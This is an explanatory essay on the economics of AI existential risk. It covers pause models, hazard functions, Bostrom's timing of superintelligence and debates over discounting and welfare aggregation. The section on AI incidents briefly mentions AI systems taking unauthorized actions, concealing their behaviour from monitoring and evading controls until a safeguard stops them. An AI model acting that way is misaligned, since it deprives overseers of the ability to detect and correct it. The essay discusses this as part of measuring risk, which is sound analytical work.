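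Which technologies speed up also matters. The 2024 result covers an acceleration of every technology together, not of AI alone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may lower risk more than any change in overall speed. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) makes a similar point about AI, that if transformative AI could arrive soon, a few years to develop protective technologies first might be quite valuable.

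### Pausing to do safety research

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, people give up consumption for safety. In Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), an AI company produces safety through research, which takes time. A pause can then make later advances safer, so it may reduce total risk even though state risk keeps building up while the company waits.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The company divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger models and research on safety. The hazard rate is

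[h(F) + k(F) × Ḟ] × e^(−S)

where F is the capability of the best model and Ḟ is how fast it improves. The first term, h(F), is state risk. The second is transition risk in proportion to speed, which corresponds to ζ = 1. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and it reduces both kinds of risk by the same percentage.

During a pause, Ḟ is zero and only state risk remains. Suppose the company afterwards resumes the path it would have followed, at the same pace. A short pause then lowers cumulative hazard only if

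learning rate × remaining hazard > current hazard

The learning rate is the share of the remaining hazard that a month of safety research removes. The remaining hazard is all the hazard still ahead on the path, and the current hazard is the state risk of staying at the current point.

Gan's numbers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% probability of catastrophe (an irreversible loss of human control), which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386. Gan assumes that half of the hazard is state risk and half is transition risk. Gan also assumes that three quarters of the hazard falls in the more advanced half of the capability range, which the company crosses in the last three months. A month of research at the usual effort removes 8.3% of later hazard (a continuous rate of 0.086).

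| Start of the pause | Learning rate × remaining hazard | Current hazard | Effect of a short pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 0.119 | 0.002 | Lowers risk |
| Month 15 | 0.090 | 0.051 | Lowers risk |
| Month 15.9 | Equal to current hazard | Equal to the left-hand side | None |
| Later | Smaller | Larger | Raises risk |

An early pause is valuable because the first model is fairly safe and nearly all the danger lies ahead. A twelve-month pause at the start cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Gan chose the learning rate to reproduce the 40% figure, so it isn't an independent finding. If the company also moves the computing power it had used for stronger models to safety research, it learns about twice as fast, and the probability falls to 15%.

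The half-and-half split between state risk and transition risk matters less for an early pause than for a late one. If all the hazard were state risk, a month's pause at the start would reduce cumulative hazard by 0.115 instead of 0.117, but pauses would stop helping at month 14.8 instead of month 15.9. If all the hazard were transition risk, a pause would help at any date, because waiting would add no hazard.

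The learning rate is the bigger unknown for late pauses. On the same path, research during a one-month pause needs to remove only 0.17% of later hazard to justify the wait if the pause comes at the start, but about 5% if it comes at month 15.

Gan mainly asks what a regulator can promise without knowing how productive safety research is. The two promises are that the hazard rate stays at or below 0.049 a month and that no level of capability arrives more than a year late. No policy can keep both if research is less than 57% as productive as in the scenario. If it is 69% as productive, a company can keep both by working only on safety for a year and then repeating the original development path with most of its computing power still on safety. The risk of catastrophe is then 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

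The gap between 57% and 69% comes mostly from transition risk. When Gan treats all the hazard as state risk, the minimum for any policy and the minimum for this particular policy differ by only about 3%.

In the model, a pause can also be worthwhile even when safety research achieves nothing. Computing power keeps growing while the company waits, so the company passes through the dangerous levels faster afterwards. In this case, a twelve-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, while a permanent limit on research computing raises it by 5.4 points. But the benefit of the pause depends on transition risk rising only in proportion to speed. Gan notes that if it rose faster than that, catching up after a pause could add risk.

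He describes the scenario's magnitudes as judgments, not estimates. Some of his conclusions hold when the magnitudes change. For example, the productivity thresholds stay the same when he lowers the full-speed probability of catastrophe to 25%, 10% or 5%. But some changes to the model's form do alter his conclusions. If half of what researchers learn stops being useful as models advance, the particular policy above needs research to be more productive than it is in the scenario.

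### The hazard function is a guess

Nobody has observed an existential catastrophe, so there are no data to fit a hazard function to. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the inputs to their simulation partly to make the graph easy to read. The 65% chance of survival is therefore an illustration, not a forecast.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses other functions to relate the hazard rate to consumption. In one, the hazard rate is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so it rises by a constant amount each year when consumption grows exponentially. In another, it levels off at a maximum. If economists agree that the hazard rate will be 0.1% a year when consumption has doubled, then after a hundredfold rise it would be 5% if it is proportional to consumption, 0.66% if it is proportional to the logarithm, and perhaps still close to 0.1% if it levels off. The long-run risk therefore depends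 heavily on which function is assumed, and Pindyck made the same complaint about climate damage functions.

The qualitative results are more robust than the numerical ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show in an appendix that their main conclusions about state risk do not depend on the exact equation. The curvature of utility also matters when the hazard rate takes other shapes. With a hazard rate that levels off, *The Economics of p(doom)* finds that the planner tolerates little risk when γ is above 1, however fast AI makes the economy grow, and much more when γ is 1 or less.

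An earlier version of the model tied the hazard rate to consumption. Thorstad objected that the growth of technology plausibly drives the most worrying risks, according to a summary of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*. Without the link to consumption, the model gave little reason to expect richer societies to be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their newer model withstands the criticism because its hazard rate rises with technology.

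The reply technically answers the objection, but people in the newer model still reduce risk by giving up consumption, and some dangerous research is cheap. If a small laboratory could engineer a pandemic, even a large cut in everyone's spending might do little to prevent that.

### Whether wealth can buy enough safety

The optimistic results require β to exceed α, so that a richer society can always become safer without becoming poorer. If α is 2.5 and β is still 2, the hazard rate rises by 41% when technology doubles, even if people devote the entire gain to safety. Aschenbrenner himself warned in the abstract of a 2019 draft that it may be impossible to avert an eventual catastrophe if risk grows quickly with the size of the economy and research runs into rapidly diminishing returns.

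Trammell and Aschenbrenner answer that in this case catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero, so the speed of growth cannot affect whether it happens. But speed can affect when it happens, as they acknowledge for γ below 1, where long-run survival is also impossible. With γ = 0.5, the hazard rate reaches 0.5% a year, and at that rate civilization can expect to last about another 200 years. At a constant 0.1%, it could expect to last 1,000. Anyone who cares about the next few centuries therefore has a reason to slow down, even if catastrophe is eventually certain.

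Even when β exceeds α, people must give up a lot of consumption for safety. In the simulation, the share of potential consumption that people keep falls by at least 1.2% a year once the planner starts to buy safety. After a century, they are giving up at least 70% of what they could consume. They still consume about twice as much as people did at the start, because technology has made potential consumption seven times larger. Voters might not accept this, since they would compare their lives with what they could have, as well as with what their great-grandparents had.

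### Whether anyone would choose the safest policy

Real governments and companies do not necessarily choose the policy the planner would. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million on reducing existential risk in 2020. They think this greatly understates the real effort, because it omits the cost of regulation and of work that also prevents smaller disasters. But they also cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley's argument that existing policy falls far short of the best policy, even for a planner who discounts the future at ordinary rates.

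They give an example in which bad policy reverses their result. Safety measures improve at a fixed pace as the calendar advances, whatever happens to technology, and the hazard rate is

0.05 × (1 + t)^k × (1 + t)^(−2)

Here t is the number of years from now, k sets how fast technology grows, and the factor of 0.05 is an addition to give realistic sizes. With k = 0.5, the cumulative hazard is 0.1 and the probability of catastrophe is 9.5%. With k = 0.9, the probability is 39%. If k is 1 or more, catastrophe is certain. Faster technology growth raises the risk in this model because safety does not speed up with it.

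AI policy may resemble this example. Legislatures and international negotiations move at their own pace, and companies that race each other do not bear the full cost of a catastrophe. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies companies competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). When each company has more resources, AGI always arrives sooner on average, but the risk of doom once it arrives rises on one side of a cutoff and falls on the other. Faster arrival under competition is therefore not always more dangerous, and how companies divide their effort between speed and safety depends on their market.

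Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that policy need not be ideal today, as long as it eventually balances consumption against safety. They argue that slowing technology is the safer course only if policy failure is severe and lasting. This is persuasive for slow-moving dangers, where later, richer generations have time to correct mistakes, but less so for AI if most of the risk arrives within a few years, as in Gan's scenario, because a policy that improves after those years comes too late.

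### What AI incidents can reveal

Developers and regulators can record smaller failures, such as AI systems that leak data or take unauthorized actions. These records could help separate state risk from transition risk, but only if the pace of development varies. In Gan's scenario, the two kinds of hazard are equal at every date on the full-speed path. The total hazard on that path would be the same if all the risk were state risk or if all of it were transition risk. An economist could not tell which of these was true from more data gathered at a steady pace.

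They would learn more from a pause. Suppose a company records 40 incidents a month while releasing new models at a steady rate, then stops releasing models but keeps the existing ones running. If it still records 40 a month, the incidents come with time and use. If they almost disappear, they came with new models, and a fall to 20 suggests an even split. The company would have to count incidents per hour of use, since customers may use the existing models more. It would also have to allow for engineers fixing flaws during the pause, because the resulting fall in state risk would look like transition risk.

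A change in the pace of releases is almost as useful as a pause for estimating ζ. If releases come twice as fast, ζ is about 1 when the number of incidents per release stays the same, about 2 when it doubles, and about zero when it halves. The age of a model when incidents occur is weaker evidence. Incidents that cluster in the first weeks after a release look like transition risk, but they may also fade because developers patch the model.

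Even a good estimate of ζ for minor incidents might not apply to catastrophes. Data leaks may build up with use, while the worst danger might come on the day a company first runs a much more capable model. A system that concealed its behaviour would leave no incidents to count. Near misses, in which a safeguard stopped a system that was evading its controls, resemble the catastrophe in Gan's model more than minor harms that did occur. Developers would need to log near misses with the age of the model and the date of its last upgrade to show whether the risk comes from each advance or from each year.

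## How far ahead the model looks, and for whom

A pause in AI development may lower the risk of catastrophe, but it also delays AI's benefits. Someone who may die during the delay loses far more from it than a civilization that will still exist afterwards. The level of risk that would justify a pause therefore depends on how far ahead a model looks and whose future it counts.

Suppose a person has 40 years left to live, and AI would either kill her at once, with probability p, or give her 400 years. If every year of life counts equally, she should accept the gamble as long as (1 − p) × 400 exceeds 40. Her break-even risk is 1 − 40/400, or 90%.

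Suppose a civilization has a million good years ahead of it if AI goes well. It can launch AI today at some risk of extinction, or spend a century making AI safe and then launch it at no risk. If the good years end on the same date either way and the century of waiting has no value, waiting loses 100 of the million good years. The break-even risk is then 100/1,000,000, or 0.01%. It is lower if life during the wait has some value.

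The length of the future is only part of the reason for this gap. If the civilization had to choose between AI now and no AI ever, and AI made every year ten times as good, it would also break even at a 90% risk. It can refuse much smaller risks because it has a better option, a safe launch in a hundred years, which the person won't live to see.

Discounting can bring the answer for a civilization close to the answer for one person. Over a very long horizon, a planner with discount rate ρ loses a share 1 − e^(−100ρ) of the value of the good years if they are delayed by a century.

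| Discount rate | Break-even risk of launching now instead of safely in a century |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 0.01% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 63% |
| 2% | 86% |

A planner who discounts at 2% a year is nearly as impatient as a person with 40 years left to live, even if the planner counts every future generation.

### Astronomical waste

Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for the long view in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*. He argued that anyone who adds up the wellbeing of all possible people should put avoiding extinction ahead of faster progress. If humanity could one day settle other star systems, every year of delay would lose an enormous number of possible lives. Extinction would lose far more, because galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays we could cause last for years or decades. By his reckoning, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would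 be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

The argument has the same form as the million-year example, so it also assumes that humanity ends on a fixed date. Toby Ord examined this assumption in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024). If humanity ends because the Sun grows too hot, a century's delay removes a century from the good years. But if humanity ends a certain time after it invents some technology or uses up some resource, a delay postpones the end as well. The civilization in the example would then lose nothing by waiting, and its break-even risk would be zero.

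In the second case, faster progress is harmful. Bringing every achievement forward by a year also brings the end forward by a year, so humanity loses a year at today's standard of living. Ord concluded that we know too little about how humanity will end to base a long-run case for faster progress on the extra time it might gain. Astronomers can estimate when the Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable, but that date matters only if nothing related to technology ends civilization first.

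### The case for people now alive

More than twenty years later, Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) analyzed the short view, which counts only people alive today and which philosophers call person-affecting. On this view, he argued, building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette, since about 170,000 people die every day without it.

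His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. People today have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching then raises life expectancy as long as the risk of catastrophe is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1%. If AI added only 20 years, this break-even risk would be 33.3%, or 66.7% if life after the launch were also twice as good.

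Bostrom then lets the planner choose when to launch. The yearly death rate is m₀ before the launch (1/40) and m₁ after a successful one (1/1,400), and safety research shrinks the risk of a fatal launch at a continuous rate r. To maximize the expected years of life of people now alive, the planner should launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

With each year of waiting, 2.5% of people lose their chance at a very long life, but the launch becomes safer for everyone else. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is 0.105, and the planner should launch when the risk reaches 18.6%. That takes 9.4 years if the risk starts at 50% and eight months if it starts at 20%.

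The planner should wait longest when safety research is fairly slow. From a 50% starting risk, the planner should wait only 3.9 years if research halves the risk each year, because the danger falls quickly. If research removes just 1% of the risk each year, the planner should launch at once, because waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime.

The table below uses the same formula to show how much the choice of beneficiary matters. The risk starts at 50%, and research removes 10% of it each year. The last two rows extend Bostrom's model by assuming that births replace deaths, so the only downside of waiting is the chance that something else wipes out humanity first. They also assume that a successful launch ends that danger.

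| Whose future counts | Launch when the risk falls to | Length of the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with 10 years left | 48% | 4 months |
| The average person (40 years left) | 19% | 9.4 years |
| Someone with 60 years left | 13% | 13 years |
| A civilization with a 0.1% yearly extinction risk from other causes | 0.9% | 38 years |
| A civilization with a 0.01% yearly extinction risk from other causes | 0.09% | 59 years |

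Bostrom points out that people's interests conflict within the first three rows. People who are old or ill, or whose lives are poor or miserable, have reason to want AI sooner than people who are young and healthy.

Discounting makes his planner more cautious because it mostly shrinks the gain from a successful launch, whereas for the civilization it shrinks the loss from a catastrophe. A 3% discount rate makes the later centuries of a 1,400-year life count for little, so the break-even risk for launching now instead of never falls from 97% to 44%. If life after the launch is much better as well as longer, discounting can instead make the planner less cautious, because an impatient person wants the better life to start soon.

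In a fuller version, Bostrom combines the 3% rate with a life that is twice as good after the launch and with extra years that gradually lose value. With the risk again starting at 50% and falling 10% a year, the planner waits 8.4 years and then launches at a 20.6% risk of killing everyone.

Bostrom also lets the speed of safety research vary. He expects the fastest progress just after developers have a system capable enough to launch, when they can test that system directly. In one scenario, research removes risk at 70% a year for about four months, then at 25% a year for a year, and then much more slowly. The best pause is about four months if the starting risk is 5%, and 1.3 years if it is 20% or 50%. He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends on the early burst of progress, which he assumes.

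### What the short view leaves out

Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He leaves the interests of future generations, the moral status of digital minds and other questions for later work. He also lists ways a pause could go wrong, such as driving AI development into secret or military programmes or becoming a permanent ban.

Readers on the forum LessWrong, where Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, mostly criticized his choice of whom to count. Jan Kulveit objected that people now alive care about more than their own healthy years. They also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, but replied that concern for children favours a later launch while concern for parents favours an earlier one, and that the wish for humanity to survive belongs in the analysis he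 had set aside.

Adding Kulveit's objection to the simplest model means assuming that each living person values humanity's survival as much as x extra years of their own life. The break-even risk then becomes 1,360/(1,400 + x), which is 76% if x is 400 and 25% if x is 4,000. A planner who counts only living people can therefore still be cautious if those people care enough about what happens after them.

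Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, argued that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to risk extinction for a very slim chance of immortality. A calculation supports his argument. Suppose a generation with 40 years left has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way to live 1,400 years. That adds 1.36 years to each person's expected life, so the break-even risk of extinction is 3.3%. If thirty generations in a row had each accepted that risk, humanity would have had a 63% chance of going extinct.

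Bostrom answered that he was working out what one view implies and would not call it the correct view. He added that voters and governments care much more about present citizens than about people in future millennia. Another commenter cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people asked about extinction in the plainest way did not find it uniquely bad. Habryka replied that governments plan many decades ahead on climate change, and that almost any politician would think it a catastrophe if everyone alive became infertile but lived happily until death. Both positions can be right, since people may care about humanity's survival without caring about future people as much as they care about themselves.

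One commenter raised the danger, separate from extinction, that a few powerful people might use AI to keep everyone else in servitude. If failure meant 1,400 years as bad as ordinary years are good, the break-even risk in the simplest model would fall from 97% to 49%.

Other readers suggested safer ways to save people alive today, such as preserving their bodies until medicine improves. Bostrom accepted that progress in preservation or anti-ageing medicine would justify waiting longer for AI. In the scenario above, with a 50% starting risk, the best pause grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years if other medicine has already brought death rates down to the level he expects from AI. With a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%, it grows to 14.9 years. He does not estimate how likely such medicine is.

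### Longer lives in Jones's model

Jones also let AI lengthen lives in the model where the planner takes a single gamble on a singularity. With γ = 2 and the common inputs, the break-even risk is 7.1% if AI doesn't change mortality and 30.4% if it also halves mortality from 1% to 0.5% a year.

Jones then made the planner more patient, which lowers the net discount rate (impatience minus the birth rate) from 1% to −0.45%. A negative rate means births add people faster than impatience reduces the weight on each year.

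| Net discount rate | Break-even risk, mortality unchanged | Break-even risk, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| −0.45% | 3.1% | 91.2% |

Patience therefore makes the planner more cautious in one column and far more willing to risk extinction in the other. In the first column, ordinary growth would bring people close to the ceiling on utility anyway, so AI only gets them there sooner. Extinction would lose the whole future, which a patient planner weighs more heavily, so the break-even risk approaches zero as the total discount rate does.

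In the second column, AI changes the discount rate itself, because mortality is part of it:

1. At a net rate of 1%, halving mortality cuts the total rate from 2% to 1.5%. A constant yearly utility that lasts forever is then worth 67 times its yearly value instead of 50.
2. At a net rate of −0.45%, the same change cuts the total rate from 0.55% to 0.05%. The multiple rises from 182 to 2,000.
3. With γ = 2, welfare is about 1,234 without AI and 7 × 2,000, or 14,000, with it. The break-even risk is 1 − 1,234/14,000, or 91.2%.

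The 91% figure depends on how close the second total rate is to zero. With halved mortality, the break-even risk would be 52% at a net rate of zero. At a net rate of −0.5%, welfare with AI would be infinite and the break-even risk would be 100%. Jones chose −0.45% to keep welfare finite.

Longer lives help in this model only by making the population larger, because the birth rate stays the same when mortality falls. If couples had fewer children, so that the population followed its old path, halving mortality would add nothing to the sum and the break-even risk would return to 3.1%.

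Jones says the constant birth rate is not important and gives a second example without permanent population growth. The same number of people are born each year, but each lives twice as long, and a planner who does not discount accepts an extinction risk of up to 50%. But the population still doubles, and if births halved, the planner would accept no risk at all. The result therefore depends more on how birth rates would respond to much longer lives than on exactly how far mortality falls.

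A planner who counts only people now alive values longer lives whatever happens to births. With γ = 2 and no discounting except for mortality, that planner would accept a 4.8% risk for a singularity alone and 52% if it also halved mortality. Jones's result at a negative net rate is weaker support for the long view than it appears, because it mixes two reasons to accept risk: living people gain time, and the future contains more people.

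### Stakes when the danger never falls

The long view treats extinction as an enormous loss because it assumes that a civilization that survives its present dangers will last for a very long time. Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward* starts from a model without that assumption, in which every century is worth v and humanity faces the same probability r of extinction in each one. The value of reducing the risk in this century alone can be derived in four steps.

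1. If humanity survives this century, it gains v now, a further v with probability 1 − r, another with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The total is v/r.
2. The chance of surviving this century is 1 − r, so the future is worth (1 − r) × v/r. At a risk of 20%, that is 4v.
3. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by f × r.
4. The gain is f × r × v/r, which equals f × v.

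The risk r cancels out, so halving this century's risk adds half a century's value, v/2, whether the risk is 20% (and the future's expected value rises from 4v to 4.5v) or 2% (from 49v to 49.5v). Even eliminating this century's risk adds only v. An infinite horizon does not make the stakes astronomical, because a civilization that survives this century faces the same risk in the next.

According to a summary of his paper, Thorstad found that the gain rises if later centuries are more valuable, but not without limit. Removing a tenth of a 20% risk is worth 0.5v if the value of a century grows in proportion to its number, and 4.5v if it grows with the square of that number. A permanent reduction achieves more. A reader commenting on the summary calculated that an AI that halved a 20% risk forever would raise the future's value from 4v to 9v, a large but not astronomical gain.

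The stakes become astronomical only if the hazard later falls a long way. Suppose this century's risk is 20%, a policy cuts it to 18%, and the risk in every later century is one of the following:

| Risk in each later century | Value of the policy |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1v |
| 1% | 2v |
| 0.01% | 200v |
| One in a million | 20,000v |

When the risk falls also matters. If humanity had to survive ten centuries at 20% risk per century before the risk dropped to 0.01%, the policy would be worth 27v instead of 200v.

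Writers who expect such a fall call the present a "time of perils". Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall this way. He finds little reason to think that governments will become wise or patient enough to cut it below 1% a century. Settlements on other planets would protect people from some dangers, but he doubts they would do much against engineered pandemics or hostile AI. He thinks the best argument for the fall is the previous section's model, in which richer societies buy more safety, but he does not think it succeeds.

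Replies to the summary focused on AI. One commenter objected that Thorstad set AI aside in a footnote, even though it is the main reason people expect a time of perils. Wei Dai argued that an advanced civilization could build defences against every known danger and would no longer have to fear surprises from new technology. A lasting risk of 10% a century would then require a threat with no affordable defence, and he put the chance that one exists at perhaps 20%. Another commenter thought it wishful to expect AI to reduce every danger almost to zero forever.

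Dai's argument matters even if it is uncertain. If the hazard has a one-in-ten chance of falling to 0.01% a century and otherwise stays at 20%, the policy in the table is still worth about 20v. Thorstad's result therefore shows how much the long view depends on a falling hazard, but not how likely the hazard is to fall.

### Extinction risk as impatience

If extinction is likely, people may never enjoy the results of what they do for the distant future. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) examines how this affects the discount rate. It starts with only two sources of impatience, a yearly chance m that a given person dies and a yearly chance M that humanity goes extinct.

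A selfish person discounts at roughly m + M, the rate of ordinary deaths plus the rate of extinction, because either ends her consumption. Someone who cares equally about all her descendants discounts at roughly m + M minus the birth rate. If births replace deaths, only M remains, because her descendants can live on after she dies but not after extinction. In that case, with m at 1% and M at 0.1%, she looks about 1,000 years ahead, while the selfish person looks about 90.

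Growiec and Prettner also show that assuming a known end date affects discounting differently from assuming a yearly risk of extinction, even when humanity's expected future is equally long. If everyone knew that humanity would end in exactly 1,000 years, extinction would give them no reason to discount the years before it. A yearly risk of 0.1% implies the same expected number of years but makes each year count slightly less than the one before.

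The paradox arises because people who come to believe that extinction is more likely become more impatient and invest less in anything whose benefits come later, including preventing extinction. A benefit that arrives in fifty years keeps 95% of its weight if the hazard M is 0.1% a year and 61% if it is 1%. Growiec and Prettner suggest that this may help explain why societies spend so little on preventing catastrophes.

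They allow one exception, for measures that people believe will lower the risk. This exception is broad, since the purpose of prevention is to lower the risk. Suppose people have log utility, value a life-year at six years of consumption, and discount the future at 2% a year for reasons other than extinction risk. To halve the yearly extinction risk permanently, they should give up 13% of their consumption if that risk is 0.1%, and 63% if it is 1%. In this case, people have more reason to prevent the danger when it is greater.

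The paradox does hold for a one-time reduction. In Thorstad's model, lowering this century's risk by one percentage point is worth 0.5v if the risk in every century is 2%, but only 0.05v if it is 20%. The paradox also applies to slow projects, such as safety research that might take decades to produce useful results. For AI, the paradox is weakest if most of the danger falls in the next few years and a solution would last, because the future after those years would still be long.

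### What evidence can decide

Several of the disagreements above are about facts. Medical research can show whether AI is lengthening lives, and population data can show whether births fall in response. Records of safety work may show how fast the risk of a launch is falling, though nobody can observe that risk directly. Whether the extinction hazard will eventually fall is also a factual question, but the evidence is much weaker because no one can watch a civilization for 100,000 years.

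Facts alone cannot determine whose future to count, so two planners could agree on every input in Bostrom's timing model and still launch AI at very different levels of risk. A planner who counts only living people would launch at a risk of 19%, while one who counts everyone who might ever live would wait until the risk was below 1%.

The discount rate combines a fact about the world, the chance of extinction, with an ethical choice about whether to give a year less weight just because it comes later. The chance of extinction can go in the survival probability instead, as long as the model doesn't count it twice. Growiec and Prettner cite a review of experiments in which the average person discounted the future by about 33% a year, while economists who model whole economies typically use about 5%. At either rate, a planner would give almost no weight to people born two centuries from now.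 Studies of behaviour cannot replace the ethical choice, because the way people trade money today against money next year is weak evidence of what they owe to people born that far in the future.

Surveys can help with the narrower question of how much of their own lives living people would give up for humanity to continue. A planner who wants to respect their preferences needs this number, which is the x in the calculation based on Kulveit's objection. Researchers could ask people to choose between, for example, ten more healthy years for themselves and a small reduction in the risk of human extinction after their deaths. The answers would probably be inconsistent, as answers about tiny probabilities usually are. Even so, a rough range for x would narrow the range of the short view's break-even risk, which now runs from 97% when x is zero to 12% when x is 10,000.

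## Adding or multiplying welfare across years and people

Two planners who count the same people and look equally far ahead can still disagree about AI, because each has to combine the welfare of many years and many lives into one number. Economists call some ways of doing this additive and others multiplicative, but they use the two words for three separate choices:

- Across years, a planner may add up yearly utilities and care only about the average total, or may also dislike gambles over the total.
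- Across people, a planner may judge a disaster only by the expected number of deaths, or may think deaths are worse when they all come together.
- Between harm and consumption, a disaster may take away a share of what people consume, or it may subtract a fixed amount of wellbeing however rich they are.

A model can make any of these choices without the others. The terms are easy to confuse because multiplying welfare across years makes a planner more cautious, while a rich planner is usually less cautious when harm multiplies consumption by a fraction than when harm subtracts from it.

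### Gambles over total welfare

Suppose total welfare from now on is 1 without AI, and AI either doubles it to 2 or, with probability p, ends everything at once, leaving 0. A planner who adds up welfare should accept AI as long as (1 − p) × 2 exceeds 1, so the break-even risk is 50%. Curvature does not change this answer, because γ was already applied in converting each year's consumption into utility.

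A planner who dislikes gambles over the total, U, can instead maximize the expected value of

V = (1 − e^(−kU)) / k

where k measures the strength of the dislike. With k = 1, V is 0.632 when U is 1 and 0.865 when U is 2, so the break-even risk is 1 − 0.632/0.865, or 27%. With k = 2 it is 12%, and as k shrinks towards zero it returns to 50%. To get a feel for these values, imagine a coin flip between total welfare of 0 and 2. The planner with k = 1 thinks it as good as a certain 0.57, and the planner with k = 2 as good as a certain 0.34.

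Economists call this form multiplicative because U is a sum over years, and e raised to minus a sum is a product. Rearranging the formula gives

1 − kV = e^(−ku₁) × e^(−ku₂) × e^(−ku₃) × …

with one factor for each year's utility. V can never exceed 1/k, however long or rich the future is.

Other curves that flatten out would also make the planner dislike gambles, but most of them make the break-even risk depend on past welfare. If V were the square root of U, the break-even risk in the example would be 29% for a planner who ignored the past, but 49% if 10 units of welfare had already accrued and the planner counted them. With the exponential formula, the break-even risk is the same whether or not the planner counts past welfare. *Models-as-Usual for Unusual Risks?* (Bommier, Lanz and Zuber, 2014) cites a proof by Bommier about planners who maximize expected utility, judge the future without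 regard to the past or the calendar date, and trade off any two years without regard to what happens in the others. Such planners must either add up discounted utility or multiply as above.

### Two planners with the same interest rate

The multiplicative planner has no pure time preference, meaning that a generation does not count for less because it comes later. Even so, this planner gives less weight to later consumption. Extra consumption is worth most in worlds that end early, because total welfare is low there, and only consumption that arrives soon can help those worlds. When consumption and the hazard rate are constant, the discount rate is

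hazard rate + k × yearly utility

The additive planner's discount rate is the hazard rate plus the rate of pure time preference. If k times yearly utility equals the rate of pure time preference, the additive and multiplicative planners discount consumption equally.

Bommier and colleagues used this to compare the two forms fairly. They built a small model that roughly reproduces the path of output and carbon in DICE, Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy. One version had an additive planner with a 1.5% rate of time preference, and the other a multiplicative planner whose k gave the same long-run interest rate. With no climate danger, the two planners chose almost identical paths for consumption and capital and reacted alike to a 5% rise in productivity.

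The economists then added a yearly chance of collapse that grows with the stock of carbon. Collapse permanently cuts people's consumption to about $1,000 a year, 85% below its starting level. Once carbon reaches three times its pre-industrial level, the added chance of collapse is 0.01% a year in the low-risk case and 1% a year in the high-risk case.

| | Additive planner | Multiplicative planner |
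|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Almost no change from a world without climate danger | Starts cleaning up production after about 15 years and never lets carbon double |
| High risk | No clean technology at first, modest cuts later | Spends about 40% of output on cutting emissions at once |

At the low risk, switching from additive to multiplicative welfare had about the same effect on the planner's choices as keeping additive welfare and raising the risk a hundredfold. The additive planner also followed a similar path at the low risk if survivors of the collapse had $10 a year instead of $1,000.

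The two planners differ over what consumption is worth. If consumption is constant, they rank gambles over the date of collapse in exactly the same way, so the multiplicative planner does not simply fear collapse more. Discounting makes distant years count for little to the additive planner, and the flattening of V does the same for the multiplicative one. But the multiplicative planner thinks total welfare will end up near its limit anyway if the world lasts, so a little more consumption today matters mainly if collapse comes soon. This planner therefore expects to lose little welfare by giving up some consumption for safety.

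With constant consumption and equal discount rates, the multiplicative planner will pay more to reduce the hazard by a factor of

1 + time preference / hazard rate

With a time preference of 1.5% a year, the factor is 16 at a hazard of 0.1% a year and about 1,500 at 0.001%, the hazard that Bommier and colleagues assume for natural dangers.

The same factor applies to Jones's gamble on AI. Suppose utility is logarithmic, a life-year is worth six years of consumption, and consumption stays constant apart from a one-time jump if AI succeeds. Both planners discount at a total of 2% a year. Part of that rate is the yearly risk of extinction from other causes, which AI does not change. The rest comes from time preference for the additive planner and from dislike of gambles for the multiplicative planner. The multiplicative planner's break-even risk then equals the additive planner's break-even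 risk multiplied by the share of the 2% that comes from extinction risk.

| What successful AI does to consumption | Additive | Multiplicative, 1% yearly extinction risk | Multiplicative, 0.1% yearly extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles it | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Multiplies it by 55 | 40% | 20% | 2% |
| Makes it infinite | 100% | 50% | 5% |

The bottom row shows that the multiplicative form has the same effect as a ceiling on utility. Although log utility in any single year has no upper limit, V does, so the planner accepts only a 5% risk even for infinite consumption when the world is otherwise fairly safe. The safer the world is without AI, the less risk this planner accepts, because there is a longer future to lose.

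These low figures come from a very strong dislike of gambles. In the opening example, where total welfare without AI was 1, k was 1 or 2. On the same scale, the planner in the last column has a k of 19, and the planner Bommier and colleagues fitted to their economy has a k of about 1,500 when only natural dangers are present. The values are so high because k alone has to account for almost the whole interest rate. An economist who thinks that people are simply impatient, or that market interest rates are a poor guide to how to treat later generations, has no reason to choose such a planner.

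The gap between the additive and multiplicative forms also depends on a fairly high rate of time preference. Bommier and colleagues reran their model with 0.1%, the rate in Stern's climate review, and reset k to match. The two planners then chose nearly the same policy, mostly because the additive planner made much deeper cuts in emissions. Someone who already rejects pure time preference can therefore keep adding up welfare with little effect on the policy they choose.

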